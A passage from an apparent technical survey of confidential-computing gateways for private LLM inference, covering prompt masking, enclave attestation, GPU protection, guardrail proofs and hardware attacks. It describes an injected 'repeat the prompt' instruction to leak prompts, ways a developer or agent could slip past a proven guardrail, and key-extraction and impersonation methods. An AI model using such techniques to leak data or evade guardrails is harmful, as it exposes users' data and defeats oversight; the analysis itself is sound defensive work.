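AEGIS and the mediation runtime both deliver the clinic's note to the provider with the patient's name in it. *Portcullis* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a gateway from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tries to hide such details from the provider too. The whole gateway runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine. The gateway replaces a name like "Alice" with a placeholder like "Name_1", sends the masked prompt, and restores the name when the reply arrives. The table linking placeholders to real names stays in the virtual machine's encrypted memory.

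The cloud company that runs the machine can normally start programs in a container or attach storage to it. Portcullis therefore has the customer define an execution policy, which lists the permitted actions. The attestation report includes the policy, so the customer can check it along with the code. If the cloud company attempts something that isn't on the list, the system alerts the customer, who decides whether to stop the deployment. If prompts are already passing through, an alert protects them less than blocking the action would.

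The main weakness is that masking misses things. Zhan and colleagues tested four methods on a general collection of texts with personal details and on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron:

| Masking method | Missed in the general collection | Missed in the Enron emails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text patterns | 78.6% | 31.1% |
| Portcullis's own recogniser | 63.5% | 0.9% |
| Presidio, a Microsoft tool | 26.6% | 4.3% |
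| BERT-NER, a language model | 11.0% | 2.2% |

Portcullis's own recogniser did so well on the emails because it uses a database of known sensitive names. A clinic's patient register is such a database, but the method would miss a relative or employer who isn't listed.

The enclave made little difference to speed. Masking took about 34 milliseconds inside it and 32 outside, while the model took 2.7 seconds. The effect of masking on the answers is harder to judge. Zhan and colleagues compared the words in replies to masked and unmasked prompts and found an average similarity of about 0.75 out of 1 for GPT-4o mini on the general collection. This comparison can't distinguish a harmless change of wording from a wrong dose.

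The evidence about the gateway's own code is limited. Zhan and colleagues call the gateway leak-proof partly because a scanner that checks Python programs for 78 known kinds of mistake found none, though they concede that no tool can rule out a breach. A scanner like this wouldn't detect a deliberate instruction to copy prompts if the instruction looked like ordinary code.

### OpenGradient's registry and signed replies

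OpenGradient also runs its whole gateway inside an AWS Nitro enclave. The gateway translates requests for several providers, collects payment, and signs each reply together with the time and a hash of the request. The signing key belongs to a measured program, as it does with the closing record.

According to OpenGradient's *Verifiable LLM Execution*, a program on the company's blockchain normally checks the attestation for customers when an administrator registers an enclave. It verifies Amazon's signature, compares the measurement with an approved list, and confirms that the enclave's keys match the attestation. Customers then take the keys from the registry. All the blockchain's validators repeat the check, so no single party can get a false attestation accepted. But customers who rely on the registry also rely on whoever approves the measurements, and if a bad program is approved, it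 would affect all of them at once. A customer can avoid this by setting OpenGradient's local client to accept only one specified measurement, much as AEGIS's sidecar does.

Xie and colleagues classify this gateway as one that customers can verify only after it has received their prompts. That is still true of the signatures on its replies, but no longer of how prompts are sent. OpenGradient's *Private LLM Inference* describes a mode in which the client encrypts each prompt with a key from the registry before sending it, so only a registered enclave can read it. The remaining difference is that AEGIS's sidecar checks a fresh attestation itself, while OpenGradient's client relies on the registry's earlier check.

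The private mode also hides who is asking. A relay receives the encrypted prompt from the clinic's internet address and forwards it to the enclave without that address. The relay can't read the note, which the enclave decrypts. This works only if the operators of the relay and the enclave don't compare records. OpenGradient recommends that sensitive deployments use independent operators for the two.

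The company's ready-made software does these checks automatically, but developers who write their own client have to get each step right. The instructions published with the gateway's source code include a step to verify the encryption key, and OpenGradient warns that without it "any network attacker could swap" the key. AEGIS's sidecar should prevent developers from skipping a check like this, because it doesn't release the prompt until every check has passed.

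For streamed replies, OpenGradient's Python software waits for the whole reply and verifies its signature before passing any of it on. This prevents an agent from acting on an altered command, but the user can't see the reply as it is generated.

Some of OpenGradient's claims go further than the design supports. It says the attestation proves that "the inference was executed correctly", but the models run on the providers' own servers, outside any enclave that OpenGradient attests. The signature can show what the gateway sent and received, but not which model the provider used. In the default payment mode, the blockchain also doesn't check the signatures on individual replies, so customers have to do that themselves.

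### How the four designs compare

All four designs keep the machine's administrators from reading the clinic's prompts while the gateway handles them, and they give customers evidence of which program has the keys. A gateway without a hardware enclave can't do either. An intruder who takes over the host gains no more access to prompts than its administrators have. How useful the evidence is depends on how much the program does.

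| Design | What runs in the enclave | Changes to the text | What the customer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | A small relay | None | The measurement, before sending |
| Mediation runtime | Routing, provider keys, pricing and signing | Adapts requests to the provider | The measurement before sending, and the closing record afterwards |
| Portcullis | The whole masking gateway | Masks and restores private details | The attestation, including the execution policy |
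| OpenGradient's gateway | The whole gateway | Adapts requests to the provider | Keys from the registry before sending, and the signature afterwards |

AEGIS is probably the easiest to justify for a clinic that uses one or two providers and can mask names itself, because an adviser could read the whole relay in a day or two. A clinic with strict rules about who may receive its notes has more reason to choose the mediation runtime, despite its longer program and limited trial. Portcullis is the only one of the four designed to limit what the provider learns, but its reviewers would have to trust a much larger system, including language models that sometimes miss a name. OpenGradient would let a clinic use many providers through one format and keep signed evidence of each exchange, but someone would have to review about eight times as much code as in AEGIS.

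## Protecting a prompt after it leaves the gateway

The enclave gateways described so far all stop protecting the clinic's note once it reaches the provider. The gateway sends the note over an encrypted connection, and the provider's server decrypts it. The provider's staff, or an intruder in the provider's network, can then read it. Portcullis removes some names before sending the note, but leaves in the symptoms and the treatment.

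The clinic can extend the protection only if the provider also runs the model in an enclave and lets outsiders check it. Engineers call this confidential inference, or private inference.

### Where the encryption ends

An enclave around the model doesn't necessarily hide the prompt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper, describes two arrangements. In one, a server outside the enclave decrypts each request and forwards the text to the enclave. The enclave can protect the model's weights from theft, but whoever runs the outer server can read the prompt. In the other, only code inside the enclave can decrypt the request. A provider could truthfully say in both cases that its model runs in a TEE, so a customer needs to ask which machine holds the decryption key.

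A gateway can fit into the second arrangement in two ways. In the first, the clinic checks the gateway, and the program in the gateway's enclave checks the model server. The program requests an attestation from the server and forwards the note only if the server's measurement is on its list of approved measurements. The gateway can still mask names and translate formats. The clinic relies on the gateway's code to do the second check properly, so the list should be part of the measured program, like AEGIS's list of destinations. The gateway also must not fall back to an ordinary provider when the attested one doesn't answer, because the operator can force a timeout.

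Alternatively, the clinic's own software can check the model server and encrypt the note with a key from the server's attestation. Even a gateway without an enclave can then pass on the note without reading it, though it can't mask or translate it. The gateway can still choose among servers that hold the right key, and it learns who sent a request, when, and roughly how long it was. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, points out that such a gateway also handles anything sent outside the encryption, so nothing that the secrecy depends on should be sent that way.

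### From the processor to the GPU

An ordinary processor enclave can run a small language model. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) ran a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on Intel processors. But large models need GPUs, which are separate devices with their own memory, and the processor's enclave doesn't automatically cover them.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include a GPU or similar chip. If the chip has no confidentiality features, the system can restrict access to it so that only the enclave can use it. Data then travels between the processor and the chip unencrypted, and the paper warns that this approach "is not airtight". If the chip has its own protected mode, as NVIDIA's H100 and newer B200 do, the processor and the GPU can set up an encrypted link. A prompt takes this route:

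1. The processor's enclave decrypts the clinic's request and prepares the text for the model.
2. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the enclave, encrypts the data again and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both devices can reach.
3. The GPU copies the data from the buffer, decrypts it and runs the model.
4. Each new token returns to the enclave by the same route.
5. The enclave encrypts the reply for the clinic.

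The host can see the bounce buffer, which contains only ciphertext. *Confidential Prompting* (Li, Gim and Zhong, 2024) notes that NVIDIA's design isolates the GPU's own memory but, unlike a processor enclave, doesn't encrypt it. If a model needs several GPUs in one server, the B200 can encrypt the NVLink connections between them.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also mention a simpler possibility in which only the chip can decrypt the request. The processor would pass on ciphertext, much like the gateway in the end-to-end arrangement, and wouldn't need an enclave.

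### Checking two chips, or several machines

The client now needs evidence about both the processor and the GPU, including evidence that they are part of the same system. Otherwise, a dishonest host could combine a report from a genuine processor enclave with one from a protected GPU in another building.

Li and colleagues built a system called Petridish that links the two reports. The client sends a nonce $n$. A program in the processor's enclave passes it to NVIDIA's attestation service, which checks the GPU and returns a signed statement. The program then asks the processor, made by AMD in their prototype, to sign a report that includes a hash of NVIDIA's statement:

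$$\rho_{\text{GPU}} = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{NVIDIA}}(g, n), \qquad \rho_{\text{CPU}} = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{AMD}}\big(m, n, h(\rho_{\text{GPU}})\big)$$

Here $g$ describes the state of the GPU and $m$ is the enclave's measurement. The host can't attach a different GPU statement without changing the hash. The client still has to trust the measured program to query the GPU it actually uses. As in any attestation, the signed values should also include the key for the client's encrypted channel.

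*confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a small company's journal app that does similar checks on its users' own devices. The app verifies AMD's signature on the processor's report, checks a fresh statement from a virtual TPM about what the machine loaded at startup, and verifies the GPU's evidence against NVIDIA's root certificates. It also refuses firmware below a minimum version. The values it accepts are part of its open-source release, so the company can't change them without publishing a new version for everyone. If any check fails, the app sends nothing and doesn't try another service.

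Some models are too large for one server, and some services process the prompt on one machine and write the reply on another. Before a machine sends readable text or the model's working memory to another, it must verify the receiving machine. The client needs to check only the first machine if that machine's measured program checks the others, as with a gateway. The connections between machines also need protection, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design does not cover the links between accelerators. Published speed tests mostly cover a single server.

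### Releasing the model's key

A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic won't publish its weights for a clinic to inspect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore separate the weights from the program that loads them. The loader contains no secrets, so the company can publish its source code for customers to review. The same loader can load many different models. The weights stay encrypted on disk, and a key-management service releases their key only after checking the enclave's attestation, much as AWS's service does for Nitro Enclaves. The service encrypts the key with a temporary public key from the attestation, so only that enclave can decrypt it. A clinic could protect its prompts in the same way.

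The security of this arrangement depends on who controls the key service. A cloud company's built-in service is the most convenient, but an attacker with the right administrator account can edit its rules and release the key to another program. The key's owner can avoid that risk by running the service on its own machine, but must then write the attestation checks correctly. The service can also run inside the enclave so that the key never leaves it, but many enclaves have no permanent storage and would lose the key on a restart. Whoever runs the service must also withdraw approval from old versions of the loader. Otherwise, an attacker can start a version with a known flaw, let it collect the key, and exploit the flaw.

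The measurement covers the loader but not the weights, which arrive later. Unless the loader also checks and reports a hash of the weights, the clinic learns that its note stayed inside the enclave but not which model processed it. The clinic would still need statistical tests to detect a cheaper substitute.

### Why one test finds a 1% slowdown and another finds 39%

Published measurements of the performance overhead vary widely. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested one H100 rented from Google Cloud. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a server with eight B200s. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing vendor. Both teams ran the same models with the protection on and off. "Tuned" in the table means that the server used software changes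 designed for confidential mode.

| Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34% to 39% |
| One B200, tuned | Qwen2.5-72B, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | Under 1% |
| Four B200s, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 1.5% |
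| Eight B200s, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 2.8% to 3.6% |
| Eight B200s, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | 14.4% |

Wang and colleagues give their losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower, confidential figure, while the table divides it by the ordinary one.

The GPU's calculations hardly slow down at all. The main cost on a single B200 comes from giving it instructions. Each command from the processor takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode because it goes through an encrypted channel. If the software sends $N$ commands to produce the next token for every request in a batch, the extra time is

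$$\Delta t \approx N \times 12\ \mu\text{s}$$

In a test with Qwen3.5-9B and vLLM, the software sent about 185 commands per step, so the predicted delay was 2.2 milliseconds. The measured time rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Larger batches are affected less because the same delay is spread over more work.

A server can reduce the slowdown from confidential mode by recording the whole sequence of GPU commands once and replaying it with a single instruction. NVIDIA calls the recorded sequence a CUDA graph. In Asad and Grunseid's simplified test program, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long when the processor sent every command separately, but only 1.04 times as long with a complete graph. Real model servers usually split the graph into pieces, which makes the reduction smaller.

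The 34% to 39% loss has another cause. A model server normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the standard software waits for the encrypted copy to finish before starting the next token. At 64 simultaneous requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. Moving the copying to a separate worker cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection. This is better evidence that tuning helps than the difference between the two single-B200 rows in the table, which are for different models.

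Encrypting the traffic between GPUs slows that traffic by 10% to 18%. Tuning the processor's software doesn't help, but operators can divide the model so that the GPUs exchange less data. Most of the exchange on the critical path happens while the model reads the prompt, so the exchange takes a smaller share of the total time as the reply gets longer. The clinic's referral letters are short, so its loss on the eight-GPU server would probably be closer to the 14.4% for 256-token replies, or the 7.4% that Asad and Grunseid measured with 512 tokens in and 512 out, than to their headline figure of 1% to 3%. Most of these results come from single runs and could be off by about 2 percentage points.

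It's unclear how much tuning could reduce the H100's loss, because Wang and colleagues didn't measure where the time went. According to Zhou and colleagues, an earlier study of the same generation of GPUs found overheads below 7% for most requests. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the larger model reached its limit sooner in confidential mode. With 32 requests in progress, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without protection, because only the protected server was already full. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity and then testing with the real workload.

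### Two customers inside one enclave

Moving the model into an enclave keeps the host from reading prompts, but it doesn't isolate customers from each other. If a clinic and a law firm use the same model server, the same program decrypts both customers' text, and the hardware treats that program as a single trusted unit. A bug can send one customer's text to the other, and a shared prompt cache can still reveal text through response times. None of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed tested whether an enclave with a shared cache keeps prompts secret from other customers.

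Separate cache salts can help here too, but the clinic should choose its own. If the gateway adds the salt outside the encryption, a dishonest operator can give its own test account the same salt and look for the clinic's cached text. The clinic's software can prevent this by generating a long random salt and putting it inside the encrypted request.

Li and colleagues wanted to protect prompts from the model's owner as well as from other users. The obvious solution is to give each user a private copy of the model in a separate virtual machine or process, but this limits how many users a GPU can serve. A model with 13 billion parameters takes up about 26 gigabytes, so an H100 with 80 gigabytes has room for only three copies. The server also loses the efficiency of batching different users' requests.

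Petridish instead splits the work between processes inside a single confidential virtual machine. Each user has a process that reads the prompt and stores the resulting keys and values, the numbers that a prompt cache contains. One shared service process writes the replies for everybody. To produce a token, each layer of the model compares a query $q$ with all the stored keys and uses the results to take a weighted average of the values. This calculation, called attention, splits exactly into two parts:

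$$A = \frac{\gamma_{\text{in}}}{\gamma_{\text{in}} + \gamma_{\text{out}}} A_{\text{in}} + \frac{\gamma_{\text{out}}}{\gamma_{\text{in}} + \gamma_{\text{out}}} A_{\text{out}}, \qquad \gamma = \sum_i e^{q \cdot k_i}$$

The user's process computes $A_{\text{in}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{in}}$ from the keys and values of the prompt, and the service process computes $A_{\text{out}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{out}}$ from those of the reply so far. If $\gamma_{\text{in}}$ is 3 and $\gamma_{\text{out}}$ is 1, $A_{\text{in}}$ counts for three quarters of the result. The service process doesn't receive the prompt or its stored keys and values, but it gets the same answer as an ordinary model server.

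The operating system inside the virtual machine keeps the processes apart. It also prevents the users' processes from accessing the network directly, because those processes can read the model's weights and might otherwise send them to a user. Both the users and the model's owner have to review the operating system and check its measurement. The model's software can remain secret because it runs without special privileges.

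Petridish's biggest weakness for the clinic is that the service process has access to the reply. A referral letter repeats the patient's diagnosis and probably the name, so hiding only the consultation note achieves little. The design also assumes the model's owner is curious but follows the rules. A dishonest owner could have the service process insert the words "repeat the prompt" into the reply, and the model might then write out the note. Li and colleagues suggest that the user's process could detect this from unusual patterns in its attention scores, but they didn't build a detector.

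Speed is another obstacle. In tests with up to 32 users, Petridish had five times better latency than running a separate copy of the model for each user, but it was still much slower than an unprotected server. Turning off the GPU's confidential mode cut the total time to about a third, because the GPU no longer had to encrypt and decrypt data every time the processes exchanged it through the processor. A faster link between processes on the same GPU could remove much of this delay.

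Edgeless Systems, a German security company, and NVIDIA described a different design in 2024. It runs the model's software in a sandbox inside the confidential virtual machine, using an adapted version of Google's gVisor. The software can receive encrypted prompts, use the GPU and return encrypted replies, but it can't write readable prompts or replies to a disk or send them elsewhere. Customers therefore don't need to read the model's code to rule out a simple backdoor, though they must trust the sandbox. If one copy of the model's software serves several customers, the same sandbox handles all their text, and a fault or a shared cache there could still leak it.

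The surest way to separate customers is still to give each one its own server. Cohere does this in Model Vault, its private model service.

### What a customer can buy in late 2026

OpenAI began testing a service called Private Inference with a small group of customers on 25 November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the service runs the company's most powerful models in attested hardware that hides prompts and replies from OpenAI. The company hasn't published a price, according to *OpenAI测试“私密推理* by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026).

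| Service | Models | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Private Inference | OpenAI's leading models | A small group of business customers, as a test |
| Cohere's Model Vault | Cohere's own models | Businesses, each with its own server |
| Phala's private inference | Open-weight models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro | Developers, who pay by the token |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own models | Users of Apple's devices |
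| Meta's Private Processing | Meta AI | WhatsApp users |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Gemini models | Users of some features on Google's phones |

Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault in September. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish the software that runs the models, so independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or leak data. Until then, customers have to trust Cohere's account of what the measured program does.

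For a gateway that serves many customers, services for open-weight models are the most practical choice. Phala's *Private Inference* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models, at \$2 per million input tokens and \$10 per million output tokens. Miller names NEAR AI and Venice as other providers that advertise their use of enclaves. Using enclaves doesn't guarantee that a service's checks are complete, and some of these companies had serious security problems in November.

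Apple, Meta and Google built their services for their own products, so at launch a gateway couldn't send the clinic's requests to them. Apple's came first, according to the 2025 essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. An Apple device sends a request only to servers whose software appears in a public log, and those servers are designed to keep nothing after they answer. Meta's service processes WhatsApp messages that previously only the people in the conversation could read. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that enclaves haven't resolved that conflict.

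Providers also have reason to read prompts, because they check for misuse of their models. OpenAI offers a separate option that keeps no customer data and automates this review. OpenAI says customers receive the full alerts, while it sees only an alert's category and severity unless a customer shares more. In September, Anthropic announced a system that stores data in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, and sends safety alerts directly to the customer. According to 凤凰网, the system covers storage and monitoring. It gives customers more control over records, but a gateway can't use it to verify the machine that runs Claude.

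### Why the provider has to agree

A clinic that prefers a particular closed model can't add this protection itself. A November 2026 review by Zhou and colleagues counted ten cryptographic or hardware defences against a model's provider: eight methods of computing on hidden data, confidential GPUs, and the zkLLM proof system. All ten need the provider's cooperation because they require changes to a server that only the provider controls, so this finding doesn't depend much on which studies the review included.

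The review covers 20 defences against the provider, and customers acting alone can use six of them. Five change the prompt before the customer sends it, for example by replacing sensitive words or keeping names on a local computer. These five protect names and other identifiers better than the meaning of a request, and stronger protection makes the answers less useful. The sixth is Gao and colleagues' statistical test of whether a service runs the advertised model.

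Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU's AI Act, and found that none requires providers to let customers verify which model handled a request or how many tokens it used.

The clinic does not need a provider's permission if it uses an open-weight model. It could run the model itself on a confidential virtual machine with an H100, which both Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rent out. The clinic would choose the software, check the attestation and hold the keys. It would also have to install security updates, pay for the GPU even when it is idle, and accept a model that may be weaker than the best closed ones.

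## How hardware attestation fails or falls short

Attestation gives the clinic evidence that software alone can't provide, but a genuine enclave can still run a harmful program. The measurement can omit something that affects the program's behavior, and the client can fail to check the measurement. An attacker can also break the hardware's protections. Even when everything works, the size and timing of encrypted traffic reveal something about its contents.

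### A proof that the safety check ran

Companies that run AI agents often say they use a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's replies or actions and blocks harmful ones. Users can't tell whether the guardrail runs. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use an enclave to prove that it does.

The developer publishes a program $f$ that contains the guardrail and handles every message to and from the agent. The hardware measures $f$ when it starts. The developer then loads the agent, $A$, which stays secret and isn't part of the measurement. For a user's message $x$, the program produces a reply $r = f(x, A)$, and the enclave's platform signs the measurement $m$ together with a hash of the exchange:

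$$\rho = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(m, h(x, r)\big)$$

The user checks the signature, compares $m$ with the measurement of the published code, and recomputes the hash.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on an AWS Nitro Enclave. Verification correctly failed in all 10 trials where they changed a line of the guardrail's code, all 100 where they altered the attestation document, and all 100 where they altered the reply. The guardrails and the agent took 25% to 38% longer inside the enclave than outside it, and each attestation added about 98 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one that could run the same agent.

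These trials tested whether a user can detect a missing or altered guardrail, not whether the guardrail makes good decisions. One of the guardrails, the model Llama Guard 3, classifies messages as safe or unsafe. It caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in a public collection, and 41% of the examples it flagged were harmless. The unsafe replies it missed would have come with a valid proof.

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. Since the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can test harmful replies against it until some get through. The developer's private agent could also exploit a flaw in $f$, for example by running commands inside the enclave, and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the agent to prompts that can't execute as code. They also want researchers to agree on which guardrails are good enough,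 because most users can't judge for themselves.

The experiment's proof also doesn't cover Llama Guard itself, only the code that requested its verdict, because the enclave called the model through OpenRouter instead of running it. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such outside services.

A gateway that masks names has the same limitation. Portcullis can prove that its filter processed the clinic's note, but not that the filter found the patient's name. If a gateway runs its filter without an enclave, the clinic has to worry about both the filter's quality and whether the operator runs it at all.

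### Bednar's examination of Venice

Venice sells access to AI models and offers an end-to-end encrypted option. In August 2026, Juraj Bednar, who wrote an open-source program for connecting to it, examined what its attestations prove and described the results in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*.

Bednar's program encrypts a prompt on the user's computer with a key from an Intel TDX attestation, so Venice's own servers carry only ciphertext. A gateway run by Phala decrypts the prompt inside an enclave and forwards it to an attested router, which passes it to a GPU server. The user relies on the gateway's code to check the router. Bednar verified the chain as far as the router and found several weaknesses:

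| Finding | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The gateway builds its code when it starts, using files saved from earlier builds | The measurement doesn't fix exactly which code runs |
| Someone may have given an administrator's login key to the enclave, and the attestation doesn't show whether they did | An administrator might be able to log in and read prompts |
| The measured settings allow public logs and detailed error messages | Fragments of failed requests could appear in the logs |
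| The gateway records the result of its check on the next machine, but a failure doesn't stop the request | A prompt could go to a machine that failed the check |
| The measurement doesn't cover the model's weights or the software that serves them | The user can't confirm which model answered |

Bednar doesn't report that anyone exploited these weaknesses. Making the gateway stop after a failed check takes a code change, which customers can confirm from the new measurement. Building the code at startup is a more basic problem, because the attestation then identifies the starting point for a build rather than a finished program that somebody has reviewed. Phala would have to publish a prebuilt version and measure that instead.

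The encrypted option also can't carry structured tool calls. Bednar's software has to infer them from the model's text, and a coding agent usually breaks after a few exchanges. A developer who needs an agent to work all day may therefore switch to an option without this protection.

Despite these gaps, Bednar concludes that the chain gives users substantially more evidence than an ordinary provider's promise not to log. That seems fair, because on a gateway without an enclave, the operator can log in, change the code or turn on logging, and no customer can detect it. At Venice, an outsider could find the gaps and publish them. But a customer who sees "private inference" and doesn't read the details may send material they would not have sent to an ordinary gateway.

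### Settings and tables that escape measurement

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) says incomplete measurement may be the most common way for such systems to fail. The essay draws on an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service by the security company Trail of Bits, which paid particular attention to settings that affect a program but aren't part of its measurement. For example, a gateway might log every prompt when started with the setting `DEBUG=1`. If the measurement covers the program but not its settings, the hash is the same whether or not the gateway logs prompts.

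Cloud machines can have a similar gap at a lower level. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the host gives it ACPI tables, which describe its hardware. The tables can contain small programs, which the virtual machine's operating system runs with access to private memory. A host could use them to take over the virtual machine, an attack known as BadAML. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says that Google Cloud publishes no signed reference values for these tables, so customers have nothing to compare them with. The essay doesn't claim that Google uses the tables this way, but a customer who wants protection from Google can't rule it out.

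Even complete evidence is useful only if somebody keeps the list of acceptable values up to date. *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (Hurst, 2026) cites a survey in which 84% of organisations named checking attestations as their main difficulty with confidential computing. It also notes that in 2022, some processors still had trusted status months after researchers had disclosed flaws in them.

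Evidence can also be genuine but describe a different machine from the one that receives the prompt. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, describe how an attacker can arrange this:

1. The attacker steals the long-term private key that a service uses to identify itself, and for which the enclave's attestation vouches.
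2. The attacker redirects the clinic's connection to an ordinary server.
3. That server creates its own session key, signs it with the stolen key, and passes on a fresh attestation from the real enclave.
4. Both of the clinic's checks succeed, so it sends the note, and the attacker reads it.
5. The attacker forwards the note to the real service and returns the real reply, so the clinic notices nothing.

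The flaw is that the attestation is tied to a key the service reuses, rather than to the current connection. Gu and colleagues' system, TLSLatch, has the enclave attest to the temporary key it has just created for this client, and holds back the client's data until the check succeeds. An attacker who has only the long-term key then can't complete the attack.

AEGIS includes a hash of its certificate in the attestation, so it should resist this attack as long as the certificate's private key never leaves the enclave. A gateway without an enclave is easier to impersonate because the clinic has no attestation to check, only the gateway's TLS key. Anyone who has that key, including the operator or a thief, can stand in for the gateway.

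### Reading keys from the memory bus

An enclave's processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker access the traffic between them.

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a module that costs less than 50 euros. The module behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). This lets the attacker corrupt encrypted data or replay an old copy.

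WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic. The researchers used it to extract the key an Intel SGX machine uses to sign its attestations (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how some of the same researchers then extended the method to newer memory and to Intel TDX.

Both of these attacks exploit a compromise in the design of server processors. Intel's original SGX for personal computers could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel gave up some safeguards and used deterministic encryption, in which repeated data produces repeated ciphertext. This lets an attacker see when the same value appears twice, even without being able to decrypt it.

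This is enough to steal a signing key. For each signature, the usual method, ECDSA, picks a secret random number $k$ and multiplies a fixed point on a curve by it. To save time, the program first stores a table of small multiples of the point, then splits $k$ into short pieces and looks up the table entry for each piece. The attacker records the ciphertext of every entry and matches it with the ciphertext of each lookup, which reveals $k$ piece by piece. A signature consists of two public numbers, $r$ and $s$. If $z$ is the hash of the signed message, $q$ a public constant and $d$ the signing key, then

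$$s = k^{-1}(z + r d) \bmod q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d = r^{-1}(s k - z) \bmod q$$

Every term on the right side of the second equation is now known. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation to obtain Intel's key.

| Attack | Platforms | Equipment and time | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | The attack defeats it |
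| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under \$1,000 and 45 minutes | The attacker extracts the signing key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under \$1,000, about 15 minutes | The attacker extracts the signing key on Intel machines |

On AMD's processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but not AMD's own attestation key.

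The manufacturers don't plan to fix these weaknesses. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected by the newest attack and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning mitigations. Intel also told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption with a software update, so the affected processors will stay vulnerable.

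The risk to the clinic depends on who has physical access to the server. A stranger would find it hard to get past the guards and biometric locks of a large cloud company's data centre, fit an interposer to a running machine and leave unnoticed. A gateway company that keeps its servers in its own building could fit one in an afternoon. The enclave is meant mainly to protect against the operator, so it protects the clinic much less on the operator's own premises than in somebody else's data centre.

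### What one stolen key does to every verifier

A stolen key does more damage than the theft of data from one machine. In a normal attestation, the hardware signs the measurement $m$, the client's nonce $n$ and the enclave's public key $pk$. An attacker with the signing key can sign anything:

$$\rho' = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(m^{*}, n, pk')$$

Here $m^{*}$ is the measurement the clinic trusts, $n$ is the nonce the clinic just sent, and $pk'$ is the attacker's own public key. The clinic finds a valid signature, a fresh nonce, the right measurement and a certificate chain that leads to Intel, so it encrypts the note with $pk'$. The attacker then decrypts the note on an ordinary computer. No enclave is involved, so reviewing the source code and reproducing the build don't help.

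Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies a machine's other attestation keys, so they could create new attestation keys and sign reports for SGX and TDX. The machine had Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate", so refusing outdated firmware wouldn't have protected the clinic.

Most verifiers accept any genuine Intel processor that reports the right measurement. An attacker can therefore buy one server, extract its key, and impersonate a service that runs on a different machine. The attacker also needs the clinic's traffic, which a gateway's operator already has. The confidentiality theorem for AEGIS includes a term for the chance of forging an attestation. For a similar gateway on Intel hardware, an extracted key would raise that term from almost zero to almost one, and the theorem would no longer guarantee anything. AEGIS uses Amazon's signature, so a stolen Intel key wouldn't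 work against it.

The attack also works on GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own and ran a language model's user interface with no protection while every check succeeded. They did this with dstack, the Phala toolkit that Bednar later found in Venice's gateway. A design like Petridish ties the GPU's attestation to the processor's report, so it depends on the processor's signature. An attacker who can forge the report can attach any GPU attestation to it.

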